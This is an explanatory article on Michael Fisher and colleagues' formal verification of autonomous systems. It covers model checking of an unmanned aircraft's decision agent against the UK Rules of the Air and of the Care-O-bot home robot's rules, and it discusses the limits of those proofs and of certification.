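# Michael Fisher's verification case studies: unmanned aircraft, a home robot and vehicle platoons

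## What did Fisher and his colleagues set out to verify, and how?

Formal verification uses mathematics or logic to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated requirement. Engineers use it mostly on software whose failure could kill people or cost a great deal. Between 2011 and 2018 the computer scientist Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, worked with several groups of colleagues to apply it to autonomous systems, machines that decide for themselves what to do and when.

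Matt Webster led the work on an unmanned aircraft, with Neil Cameron, Mike Jump and Fisher as co-authors. Webster also led the study of Care-O-bot, a robot that helps people at home, with a team that included Clare Dixon and Kerstin Dautenhahn. Maryam Kamali led the study of vehicle platoons, in which road vehicles follow one another automatically behind a human driver. Kamali's co-authors were Louise Dennis, Owen McAree, Fisher and Sandor Veres. Only Fisher co-authored all three studies. Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain the reasoning behind the projects most fully in *Verifying autonomous systems*, a 2013 article for *Communications of the ACM*.

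### The gap the operator leaves

Regulators treat an aircraft and its pilot as separate matters. In *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) describe this division as "safe to fly" and "flown safely". Engineers show that the aircraft is fit to fly, and a qualified pilot then flies it according to the operating rules. Nobody certifies the pilot's decisions as part of the aircraft. Safety analysts usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely take the analysis further.

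That assumption no longer holds once software makes the decisions. Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) point out in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that the functions the regulations leave to an on-board pilot must now be certified too, which means a regulator must approve them based on evidence that they meet the rules.

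Before software that replaces a pilot can be verified, someone has to write down what the pilot did, and nobody has done this fully. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) observe that regulators expect trained operators to behave professionally but never spell out what that involves. For example, no rule tells the operator to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because a human pilot would notice one coming off, but a programmer has to provide for that check. They suggest starting from the human licence, listing what the examiners test and what they take for granted, and turning both lists into requirements for the software.

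### Separating decisions from control

The method depends on how engineers build the machine. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a three-layer design. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as sensors and engines. Above it, control software makes continuous adjustments, as an autopilot does when it holds a course. A separate program at the top makes the large, occasional decisions. In the aircraft, this program decides when to taxi, where to fly and what to tell air traffic control, and the flight control system works out what the engine and control surfaces must do.

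Each layer suits a different kind of evidence. Engineers can test hardware in real conditions and analyse or simulate the control software. Fisher and his colleagues reserve formal verification for the decision-maker, because an exhaustive check is feasible there. The control layer has a vast and possibly infinite range of states, since speeds and positions vary continuously. The decision-maker rarely receives such numbers. Instead, it receives alerts about whether a threshold has been crossed and chooses among a handful of options.

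Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, leave the continuous side of the system out of their analysis. Fisher told Luke Muehlhauser, in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that the aim is to keep the decision-maker as small as possible because the proofs scale badly as rules are added, even though the rules stay fairly readable. He also conceded that he had only anecdotal evidence of how many real machines have a separate decision-maker like this. The method can't be applied to a machine whose choices come from one large neural network, because it has no separate decision-maker to verify.

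### Agents with beliefs and plans

In the aircraft and platoon studies, the decision-maker is a rational agent, a program with explicit reasons for what it does. It follows the belief–desire–intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, and they may be wrong. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are what the agent is meant to achieve, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Webster and colleagues stress that these terms are a metaphor, useful because people already explain behaviour this way.

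Both teams wrote their agents in Gwendolen, a language for BDI programs. A Gwendolen programmer supplies plans of the form

`trigger : guard <- body`

The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or a new goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals. If the trigger occurs while the guard is true, the agent carries out the steps in the body. In the aircraft, the goal of completing the mission triggers one such plan. Its guard requires that the agent does not know its phase of flight and does not believe that its connection to the other systems is working. The only step in its body is to send a request to connect.

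The agent chooses among plans that a programmer wrote in advance. In *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) list a basic BDI agent's inability to learn from experience or work out new plans from first principles as a drawback. However, this makes verification easier because the program being verified stays the same.

The home robot's decision-maker was a set of IF-THEN rules rather than a BDI program. The team modelled it in Brahms, a language for describing people and machines as interacting agents.

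### Checking every run

All three studies use model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a model to check whether a property, a requirement written as a logical formula, always holds. If the property fails, the tool returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in the violation. Unlike testing, which samples only some of the possible runs, model checking covers every run in the model.

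The formulas come from linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true now and at every later moment, and ◇p that p is true at some moment, now or later. For agents, Fisher's group added B for what the agent believes, G for its goals, I for its intentions and A for its actions. One property that Fisher, Dennis and Webster give for a search-and-rescue robot is

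□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The formula means that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty.

SPIN, a widely used model checker, works on a model written in the language PROMELA. If someone writes that model by hand, the proof covers only the model, and a discrepancy between the model and the program can go unnoticed. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) instead does program model checking, which means it runs the agent's own code in a modified Java virtual machine and explores both branches wherever the run could go two ways. Kamali's team verified the same agent code that they ran in simulation and on real vehicles.

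AJPF is slow, and in 2013 Dennis, Fisher and colleagues called this their most urgent problem. The platooning team could not use it to check a whole platoon or questions of timing. They used Uppaal, a model checker for state machines with clocks, for both. AJPF checks the agent's real code, but its users still have to model the agent's environment, including the sensors, the people and the other vehicles.

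### A delivery cart at a door

An invented example shows the whole procedure. A hospital delivery cart may pass a certain door only if it believes it has permission:

□(A pass → B permission)

A door controller grants permission by radio, sometimes at once, sometimes late and sometimes never. The programmer writes this plan:

`+at_door : B parcel <- ask; pass`

When the cart comes to believe it is at the door, and believes it is carrying a parcel, it asks for permission and then passes. The model has six states.

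| State | What the cart is doing | Does it believe it has permission? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rolling along the corridor | No |
| 2 | At the door, about to ask | No |
| 3 | At the door, has asked, no reply yet | No |
| 4 | At the door, has received a reply | Yes |
| 5 | Passing the door | Yes |
| 6 | Passing the door | No |

The checker starts in state 1 and follows every branch. If the reply to the cart's request arrives before the next step, the run is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the property holds throughout. If it does not, the plan continues anyway and the run is 1, 2, 3, 6. In state 6 the cart passes without believing that it has permission, so the checker returns this run as the counterexample. Tests with a door controller that always answered quickly might never reveal this fault.

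Gwendolen has a notation for the repair. An asterisk before a belief suspends the plan until the agent holds that belief:

`+at_door : B parcel <- ask; *permission; pass`

The cart now stays in state 3 until a reply comes. It can no longer reach state 6, so it passes only in state 5, where it believes it has permission. The property therefore holds in every run of the model.

The property would also hold for a cart that never moved. Fisher and colleagues raise the same worry about an air traffic system that prevents every conflict by grounding all the aircraft. Proving that the cart eventually gets through requires assuming that a reply eventually comes. The door controller in the model also can't withdraw permission. If it could, the checker could find a new counterexample in which the withdrawal arrives just after the wait ends and just before the cart moves.

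Now suppose that the cart picks up a message meant for another cart and takes the permission for its own. A nurse is kneeling behind the door, and the cart hits her. Throughout this run the property is true: the cart passed, and it believed it had permission. The formula contains only the belief. To reach the fact, one needs a further premise, □(B permission → permission), which rules out false beliefs about permission. From the two together it follows that □(A pass → permission). But the added premise is about radios and message formats, and no amount of checking the plan will establish it. (Even a genuine permission would not have helped the nurse if the door controller had not known she was there.)

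### Choices and outcomes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit and argue that the agent's choice is still the right thing to verify. Their practical reason is that nobody can build an exact model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. An analyst can, however, list the kinds of information the agent might receive, use the model checker to try every combination, and establish what the agent chooses in each case.

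They also appeal to the way we judge people. We call someone's conduct safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. The corresponding demand on an agent is

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

One property to verify is that the agent does not intend an outcome it believes will eventually lead to something bad. Verifying this distinguishes a machine that causes harm by mistake from one that goes ahead knowing the danger. Regulators may also care why a machine acted. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid a crash.

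For a satellite, the team could verify that once it believes it has left its path, it forms an intention to return. No one can prove that it will always stay on the path, since a broken fuel line might push it off. Some attempts at proof failed and exposed real bugs. In one case, a request to move arrived during a repair, and the satellite tried to head for two places at once.

Correct choices based on false beliefs can still be unsafe, as when the cart hits the nurse behind the door. Fisher and his co-authors therefore separate two tasks. One is to show that the system makes only correct choices given what it believes. The other is to find out how accurate and reliable those beliefs are, which may require quite different techniques. Their article addresses only the first task.

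This division of labour is sound, and the cart's two premises show how the results would fit together, but it only partly answers the objection. The comparison with people also supports the objection, because a medical examiner will ground a pilot with failing eyesight even if the pilot makes faultless decisions. The proof's value therefore depends on how hard it is for the machine to form correct beliefs. This is fairly easy for a cart with a reliable radio, but very hard for a car that has to recognise a child in heavy rain.

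Fisher made the same distinction when writing for a general audience. Accidents can still happen, but one might prove that a robot never means to cause harm. He added that the main difficulty is then deciding what to prove. The property "never choose to harm a human" is too crude, because a medical robot may injure a patient by pressing on their chest to resuscitate them.

### Fisher's position now

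Fisher has since moved to the University of Manchester, but the core argument has changed little. Dennis and Fisher's 2023 textbook, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, still starts from the point that engineers used to ask what a system does and when, and must now also ask why it chooses to do it. The book gives more room to the other half of the problem, which is recognising when the world departs from the model behind a proof. It includes a chapter on doing this through runtime verification, the monitoring of a system as it operates. Fisher does not regard monitoring as a substitute for proof. In the slides of a 2021 talk, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, he complained that it is far too popular to let a system do what it wants and rely on a monitor to flag anything bad.

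Fisher acknowledges that how to verify the beliefs themselves remains an open question. Leahy, Asgari and seven colleagues, including Fisher and Dennis, write in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) that it is not clear how to verify that a system's picture of its surroundings is correct. They also note that a monitor may detect that a car's brakes have weakened but cannot by itself determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid some conditions or stop altogether. The *Proceedings of the IEEE* accepted *Open-world verification*, a paper by the same nine authors on the same challenges, in January 2026.

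Fisher is blunter about machine learning than he was in 2013. In *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter*, Fisher (2025) argues that any case for the correctness of a data-driven system is inherently probabilistic, because it usually rests on unknown distributions of data. He wants symbolic components, whose rules people can inspect and verify, to make all the critical decisions. His argument is about what one can prove, so making learned models more capable does not refute it. But it does strengthen the objection from false beliefs, because Fisher assigned pattern recognition to machine learning in the 2021 talk, and a robot designed this way may get many of its beliefs from the component with the weaker guarantees.

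Fisher also co-wrote the proposal for a 2026 robotics workshop, *AI and the verification of autonomous systems*. The workshop's topics include how to verify planners built on large language models and where autonomy without AI may remain preferable.

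## Can a model checker show that an unmanned aircraft obeys the Rules of the Air?

The law already supplied many of the requirements for the aircraft. The UK's Rules of the Air tell pilots how to avoid one another, when they may taxi and how low they may fly. According to *Certification of a Civil UAS* (Cameron, Webster and colleagues, 2011), the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) expected an unmanned aircraft in shared airspace to be at least as safe as a manned one, comply with the existing rules and need no special help from air traffic control. But manufacturers wanted regulations before they built such an aircraft, and regulators were reluctant to write any until they had seen one. Webster's team hoped to ease this deadlock with a virtual aircraft whose decision program they could check against the rules pilots follow.

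### Three rules

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), took three rules from a text of about 15,000 words. They avoided rules about heights and distances, which their model did not contain, and rules that depend on vague notions such as likelihood. The three were:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
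- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The first two can conflict. Suppose the aircraft is near an aerodrome and about to change heading when another aircraft comes straight at it. One rule requires a right turn and the other a left turn. The team settled the matter in the formulas:

□(objectIsApproaching → direction = Right)

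□((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching) → ¬(direction = Right))

The condition ¬objectIsApproaching switches the aerodrome rule off whenever something is approaching, so collision avoidance takes priority.

The first model, written in PROMELA, had a decision-maker called the Executive, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The sensor unit and navigation manager raised alerts at arbitrary moments, not in response to a simulated airspace, and SPIN explored the possible sequences. All three properties held.

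The team then rewrote the Executive as a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans and checked it with AJPF. The formulas now described beliefs. In one, whenever the agent believes an object is approaching, it believes its direction is to the right. The printed aerodrome formula for this agent lacks the exception for an approaching object, so the two turning rules can both hold only if the agent never has all the relevant beliefs at once. The team does not comment on the change.

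*Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a technical report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues from the same year, contains a more obvious error. Its taxiing formula for the agent has a stray negation, so a taxiing aircraft satisfies it only by *not* believing that it has clearance. The conference paper has the correct formula. These may only be printing errors, but a model checker tests whatever formula it receives, so someone has to check the formulas against the law.

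SPIN needed milliseconds to check a rule, while AJPF needed minutes or hours. The team still saw reasons to use AJPF. PROMELA, SPIN's input language, has no built-in beliefs or goals, so a programmer must build them from ordinary variables, which becomes awkward as the behaviour gets more complex. AJPF also checks the program that actually runs.

To test whether AJPF would catch a realistic mistake, the team changed the agent so that it no longer gave collision avoidance priority over navigation. The agent then began to turn right to avoid an object, but turned left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on rule.

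### When a good pilot breaks the rule

Webster and colleagues next gave the agent plans that take account of the other aircraft's likely intentions. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn to its own left, and a right turn would make a collision more likely. A sensible pilot would turn left too. With the new plans, the agent no longer satisfied the original head-on formula. They replaced it with three: turn right if the other aircraft intends to turn right, left if it intends to turn left, and right if its intention is unknown. The new agent satisfied all three.

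The law leaves room for this, since a pilot may depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, according to the explanatory note to the Department for Transport's *Rules of the Air Regulations 2015*, which have since replaced the 2007 rules. However, the agent now obeys the team's reading of the rule, and the proof would be of no use unless a regulator agreed with that reading.

These checks also assumed a sensor that never missed anything. For the technical report, Webster and colleagues dropped this assumption and used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. With a sensor that detected 95% of head-on approaches, the aircraft responded correctly on only 87% of the paths through the model. The figure is probably below 95% because one path can contain several encounters, and a single miss violates a property that must always hold. Aviation regulators ask for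 far greater reliability. Patchett and colleagues give the target for a catastrophic failure as less than one in a billion flight hours.

### Twenty-three properties

By 2014 the team had a fuller virtual aircraft, VEC123, which flew in a simulator. Its planned mission ran from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland. The new Executive took it through eleven phases, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing in at the destination.

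The Executive polls seven subsystems in turn: air traffic control communications, the detect-and-avoid sensor, environmental reports, fuel, navigation, the route planner and vehicle health. Polling stops them from flooding the Executive with messages. It also limits state-space explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states the model checker has to explore as choices are added.

Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties for this agent. Eight came from the Rules of the Air. The other fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the things a competent pilot does that the rules leave unwritten. In slightly simplified notation, three of the 23 are:

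□(B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven)

□◇ B polled(atc)

□(A enactTaxiRoute → B fuelLevel)

The first is the permission rule again. The second requires the agent to keep checking for messages from air traffic control, however long the flight lasts. The third requires only that the agent have some belief about its fuel level before it starts to taxi, so an agent that knew its tank was empty and taxied anyway would satisfy the formula.

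Some of the airmanship properties would be too obvious to state in a pilot's manual. For example, the agent must eventually stop trying to complete a mission it has already completed.

A formula can also be stricter than the law. One rule forbids an aircraft from leaving for certain aerodromes if it cannot reach them by radio and the forecast is bad. The team's formula requires the aircraft to stay at the ramp forever once these conditions arise, even if the cloud lifts an hour later. This is cautious, but an operator would not want it.

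The treatment of collisions is more troubling. The team took three separate rules: turn right when head-on, take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and do not fly so close to another aircraft as to create a danger. They translated all three into the same formula:

□(B intruderAircraft → ◇ B emergencyAvoid)

Whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in its emergency-avoidance phase. The formula does not mention turning right. It also sets no deadline, since ◇ is satisfied however late the response comes. (The authors suggest real-time model checkers such as Uppaal for rules that need time limits.)

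Webster and colleagues defend the translation by arguing that the Executive takes "all possible measures" when it selects emergency avoidance, because the aircraft's design gives it no other way to prevent a collision. The planner then calculates a route that passes the intruder on the right, and the flight control system flies it. The researchers assume that the sensor detects every intruder and that the planner always chooses routes clear of other aircraft.

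The formula is a reasonable account of the Executive's duties, but it would still be true if the planner always turned left, and the head-on rule's only specific instruction is to turn right. The 2011 agent chose its own direction, so AJPF could check the turn. In the 2014 design, the planner makes that choice outside the program that AJPF checks, so the later study proves less about this rule, although it covers many more rules.

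### Keeping 500 feet apart

Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The rule is about low flying, but the team assumed that 500 feet was also a sensible minimum distance between aircraft. To check it, they needed a model of the environment that included positions and speeds. They first described the work in 2012, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, and again in 2014.

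They modelled one encounter. An intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft, at the same constant altitude, and takes no avoiding action. When it comes within sensor range, the Executive selects emergency avoidance and the aircraft turns right. Once the intruder is out of range, the aircraft turns left to resume its route. The team cut the Executive down to the plans it needed for this manoeuvre and checked

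□¬B separationUnsafe

The environment model gives the agent the belief separationUnsafe exactly when the distance is below 500 feet, so the agent cannot have false beliefs about separation in this model.

With a fixed sensor range of 20,000 feet, the model has only one possible run. Fisher and his colleagues acknowledge that checking it looks like ordinary testing, but they say the checker examines every step against a formal property and returns a full trace if any step violates it, which is a modest advantage. They then had AJPF vary the sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps, and the property held in all 1,001 cases.

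The flight simulator provided a check on the model itself, and the two disagreed:

| Where the encounter took place | Sensor range | Minimum separation |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's model, instant turns | 16,700 ft | 944 ft |
| Checker's model, instant turns | 20,000 ft | 1,129 ft |
| Checker's model, gradual turns | 20,000 ft | 929 ft |
| Flight simulator | 20,000 ft | 820 ft |

In the checker's model, the aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated aircraft turned gradually. The team measured the simulated aircraft's turn rate as 0.83° per second and added it to the model, which reduced the gap between the two figures from 309 feet to 109. They suggested that the remaining gap might come partly from the time the aircraft takes to roll, which the model still left out. They then repeated the check over all the sensor ranges, and the property held again.

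The model erred in the dangerous direction by putting the aircraft further apart than the simulator did, but the margin was large enough to cover the error. Shortening the sensor range removed 185 feet in the first model. If it removed the same amount in the simulator, about 635 feet would remain.

### Why more realism can mean less coverage

A more realistic environment model may not give a more reliable proof, as Webster and colleagues explain. Suppose the sensor can send the Executive only one bit, which indicates whether an intruder is approaching head-on. The checker tries both values. The Executive must receive one of them whatever the traffic is doing, so the check covers every decision it could make in response. Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning it allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more.

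If a simulated intruder with a position and a speed replaces the bit, the Executive receives only the messages that the intruder's path produces. If that path never brings the intruder head-on, the sensor never raises an alert and the avoidance plans never run, so the check could succeed despite a bug in those plans.

A model checker can test the 500-foot rule only if the model includes distances, because the formula for the rule refers to them. Fisher and his co-authors recommend using several models with different levels of detail, and varying the sensor range and the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, though each addition makes the check slower.

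Varying more numbers would still cover only the cases someone had listed. A general guarantee needs a different kind of proof for the manoeuvre itself. In 2009, Platzer and Clarke used a proof assistant to show that a circular avoidance manoeuvre for two aircraft is free of collisions in all cases. Combined with a proof that the agent always starts the manoeuvre in time, a result like this would come much closer to what the rule requires.

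### The fuel bug

The clearest evidence that the method is useful comes from a mistake nobody planted. The team had already flown VEC123 in the simulator when they checked the Executive against their properties. Most held, but some failed, including this one:

□(B fuelLevel → ◇¬B fuelLevel)

The agent must eventually delete each belief it holds about its fuel level. Otherwise an old reading could remain alongside a new one, and the agent might use the old one to approve a route it lacks the fuel to fly.

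AJPF reported the violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The team ran AJPF again in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs at each step. In the faulty state, the aircraft was back at the ramp at Sumburgh and its mission was over, but the agent still believed that the aircraft had 200 litres of fuel.

This pointed to the plans for approach and landing, but those plans deleted the fuel reading correctly. The team then went through the whole program and found that the agent received a fuel reading at three points (before taxiing out, before the approach and before taxiing in) but deleted it at only two. The missing deletion belonged at the start of the mission, after the planner returned a taxi route. The team added one instruction to one plan and ran AJPF again. The run took 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds and found no errors. It took far longer than the first because a checker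 can stop at the first violation, but must search every possible execution to show that there is none.

The simulated flights had missed the bug because the team always gave the aircraft enough fuel. A test with a nearly empty tank might have exposed it. Model checking did not require anyone to choose that scenario, but someone still had to write a property about stale fuel readings.

### What a regulator could do with the results

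In 2011, Webster and colleagues described conformity with the Rules of the Air as one piece of evidence for a certification application. They do not claim to have shown that the aircraft is fit for certification. The sensors, actuators and flight control system would also need certifying, both separately and together. The 2014 paper adds that the team assumed they had the right requirements and had translated them accurately.

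Some rules may be impossible to translate into logic. For example, an aircraft must leave the landing area "as soon as it is possible" after landing, which is more urgent than "eventually" but sets no specific time limit. Still, much of the rulebook looks manageable, since Liu expressed sixty of the rules in LTL in a 2012 master's thesis at Liverpool.

Webster and colleagues say that AJPF, the checking tool, would also have to go through rigorous tool qualification, an assessment of whether its output can be trusted, before a regulator could accept its results. They were encouraged by DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the main standard for airborne software, which gives formal methods more attention than its predecessor and has a supplement on them, DO-333. However, the standard's general acceptance of formal methods does not qualify AJPF itself.

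Patchett and colleagues think it unlikely that a regulator will ever certify an unmanned aircraft on virtual evidence alone. They value such evidence for helping a test team concentrate on the situations the decision software is most likely to handle poorly.

Any such evidence also goes out of date when the rules change, and the 2007 rules that the team formalised stopped applying on 30 April 2015. The UK now uses its own version of the Standardised European Rules of the Air (UK SERA), together with the 2015 regulations that supplement it. The rule about permission to taxi survives in the 2015 regulations for aerodromes without air traffic control, while the main rules on avoiding collisions are in UK SERA. The Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Standardised European Rules of the Air* warns that the British and EU versions have diverged, even where rules share a number and title. It also says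 that the regulator plans to merge the UK texts into a single rulebook. Anyone who wanted to use the 2014 properties today would have to compare each one with the current wording.

The aircraft changes too, as its parts wear out. Because this wear and shifts in conditions can happen after a machine is certified, *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the machine monitor whether it is still within the limits under which the regulator approved it. It would carry a safety model, which describes those limits, and a self model, which describes how its parts should behave. It could detect that it was leaving the approved limits and respond, but it could not renew its own certificate.

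The team's example is an unmanned aircraft that must report its status to the ground at least once a second. According to the aircraft's self model, the antenna works if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. If the antenna is damaged, a monitor concludes that the aircraft can no longer send, and alerts the agent. But the damage implies only that at least one of the two functions has failed, so the agent can check whether sending still works, look for another way to communicate or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing. The team expected to write the first monitors by hand, because the safety documents that support a certificate are long and informal.

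Fisher and colleagues also stress that certification is a legal rather than a scientific judgement that the risk is acceptable, and that it does not guarantee safety. Fisher, Mascardi and others therefore address regulators directly in a 2020 article. They divide an autonomous system into three layers, discuss how a regulator might certify each, and set out a roadmap towards doing so.

British institutions are now working on the same problem. *Aviation Autonomy* (2025), a consultation by the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law, examines pilots' legal duties and asks who should be responsible when software performs them. The government must give an interim response within six months of the final report's publication in April 2026 and a full response within a year, according to the *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026).

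In its AI strategy of November 2024, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) wrote that it needs to be "absolutely certain" that any AI involved in flying an aircraft will always decide correctly. Testing cannot provide that certainty. Model checking can come closer, but only for the decisions an agent makes given its beliefs. In a later letter, the CAA said it would finish its current work on regulating AI in September 2026 and planned to publish initial guidance early in 2027.

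## Can a home robot be verified when the person it serves is unpredictable?

Pilots who share the sky with an unmanned aircraft follow published rules, but the person a home robot serves may cook, nap, change their mind or ignore it, which makes the robot harder to verify. Webster, Dixon, Fisher and their colleagues faced this problem with Care-O-bot, a mobile robot that the research institute Fraunhofer IPA designed as a kind of butler. It has an arm with a three-fingered gripper, a tray, coloured lights and a synthetic voice. It worked in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a suburban three-bedroom house with more than 50 sensors that can detect, for example, an open fridge door or someone sitting on the sofa.

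A database of 31 default rules determines what the robot does, such as answering the doorbell or reminding the resident to take medicine. The team verified these rules but not the software that steers the robot around the furniture. *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2014) described a first version of the work. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2015) then used more realistic models of the resident.

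### From a database query to a model

Each rule has a condition and a list of actions. One rule applies when the tray is raised and empty. The robot turns its light yellow to show that it is moving, lowers the tray, turns the light white and updates the database. The team rewrote the rule in IF-THEN form and then as a Brahms "workframe", which lists what an agent does when a condition holds. A program called BrahmsToPromela translated the Brahms model into PROMELA for SPIN. The first half of the condition, that the tray is raised, changed along the way:

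| Stage | How the condition appears |
|---|---|
| Database query | `SELECT * FROM Sensors WHERE sensorId=500 AND value = 1` |
| IF-THEN rule | `tray_is_raised` |
| Brahms | `knownval(current.trayIsRaised = true)` |
| PROMELA, following the translator's naming pattern | `CareOBot_trayIsRaised[cob]` |

The PROMELA version is an array with one entry per agent or object, because agents in Brahms can hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. The entry at index `cob` holds what the robot itself believes.

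Entry 500 in the `Sensors` table is a variable that the rules update, not a sensor reading. When the tray rule finishes, it sets "raised" to false and "lowered" to true. If the motor jammed without reporting a fault, the database would still list the tray as lowered.

### Four requirements

The team checked four properties:

- If the resident tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
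- If the resident tells it to go to the sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet offered to watch with them, it eventually goes to the sofa and offers.
- At 5 p.m., the robot comes to know that the resident's medicine is due.

With a subscript on B to show who holds the belief, the first and last are:

□(B<sub>robot</sub> B<sub>person</sub> goToKitchen → ◇ B<sub>robot</sub> location = kitchen)

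□(B<sub>clock</sub> time = 5pm → ◇ B<sub>robot</sub> medicineDue)

In the first formula, the robot has to believe it is in the kitchen. The team assumed perfect sensors, so in the model that belief is always correct. The last formula doesn't require a reminder, so a robot that knew the medicine was due and kept quiet would satisfy it. Webster and colleagues write later in the article that they had shown the robot will always remind the person, but this formula can't establish that.

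### Four versions of the resident

The robot's rules are deterministic, so all the uncertainty in the model comes from the resident. In the first version, the day runs from noon to 9 p.m. Each hour the resident watches television, moves to the living room, moves to the kitchen, sends the robot to either room, or does nothing.

Real people do much more than this, so the team used a log of one person who lived in the Robot House for about four days and 11 hours. Software inferred the person's activities from the sensors. For instance, it recorded that someone was asleep if they were in bed and the bedroom lamp had been off for five seconds. The log had 569 entries, each marking the start or end of an activity.

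The second model replays the log exactly. The third lets the resident choose freely among 26 activities, 22 of them from the log, but only one at a time. People in the log did several things at once, so the fourth model uses the 133 combinations that the software found there, such as sitting in the dining area while eating and taking medicine.

| Model of the resident | States explored | Time per property |
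|---|---|---|
| Six options each hour | 302,160 for three properties, 576,317 for the television offer | 10–18 seconds |
| Replay of the log's first 21 hours | 45,272–114,501 | 3–8 seconds |
| 26 activities in any order | 1.1–1.3 million | Under 2 minutes |
| 133 combinations of activities | 4.2–4.6 million | About 14 minutes |

All four properties held in all four models.

The replay stops at 21 hours because of a limit in SPIN. The translator declares names for the agents' states, and SPIN allows at most 255 names in that kind of declaration. The full log needed more than 500 workframes for the resident alone, which produced too many names.

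A replay has only one possible course of events, so checking it is much like running a simulation. Webster and colleagues see an advantage in using SPIN to test the run against an exact formula, because nobody has to judge from the output whether the robot met the requirement. They also propose comparing the model with what the real robot did over the same 21 hours, since a mismatch would reveal an error in the model, but they report no results from this comparison.

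The replay may also have been an easy test. When the team built the third model, they had to add four activities from the first model that were missing from the log. These probably included the two orders to the robot. If nobody in the replay sent the robot anywhere, the first two properties held only because their conditions never arose.

### States that SPIN might have skipped

SPIN records the states it has visited so that it does not explore them again. To save memory, the team used hash compression, which stores a short numerical fingerprint of each state. If two states share a fingerprint, SPIN treats the second as already visited and may never explore what follows it. Stern and Dill, who analysed and improved this kind of method, warn that it can cause verification to miss design errors.

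The risk depends on the length of the fingerprint. Debian's copy of the SPIN manual lists lengths from 32 to 56 bits, with 48 as the default. Webster and colleagues do not give the length they used. If it was 48 bits and the fingerprints were effectively random, there was about a 4% chance that at least two of the 4.6 million states in the largest run shared one. With 32 bits, one would expect more than 2,000 clashes. A clash would matter only if it hid a violation. The search was therefore not strictly exhaustive, although this is a minor worry with the default setting.

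Webster and colleagues had good reason to accept the risk, because their laptop had only 16 gigabytes of memory. In the first version of the study, they needed about 10 gigabytes for 652,573 states without compression. At that rate, the largest of the later models would have needed about 70 gigabytes.

### Do four models give more assurance than one?

Webster and colleagues argue that each model gives some assurance that the robot is safe for one person in the house, and that all four together give "an even greater degree of assurance". The argument has some merit, because the later models could have exposed a fault that appears only when activities overlap.

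But the four models share many assumptions, and a wrong one can cause the same error in all four checks. Each has a single resident and perfect sensors. When the robot offers to watch television, the person always accepts, although the real tablet also lets them decline. The 133 combinations come from what one person happened to do in less than five days.

Another study of the same robot shows how much this matters. Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, translated the 31 rules by hand for a different model checker, NuSMV. They included two features that the first Brahms study had left out. One is priority: the robot does one thing at a time, and if several rules apply, it picks the one with the highest priority. The other is interruption: a more urgent rule can cut off certain behaviours before they finish. (The Brahms code printed in the 2015 article still gives lowering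 the tray and offering television the same priority. In the robot's database, the television offer ranks higher.)

Dixon and colleagues also removed the resident. Their model lets the doorbell, the fridge door, the television and the other sensors change at any moment. It has 130,593 reachable states, and each check took between 6 and 12 seconds. Three of their seven properties held. For example, the robot always finishes its warning about an open fridge door once it has started.

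The other four failed, including two that matched properties from the first Brahms study: going to the kitchen when told and offering to watch television. Dixon and colleagues report that they could not prove any of the properties from that study. Suppose the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, an interruptible task with priority 40. If the doorbell then rings, the robot may never reach the kitchen, because answering the door has priority 70.

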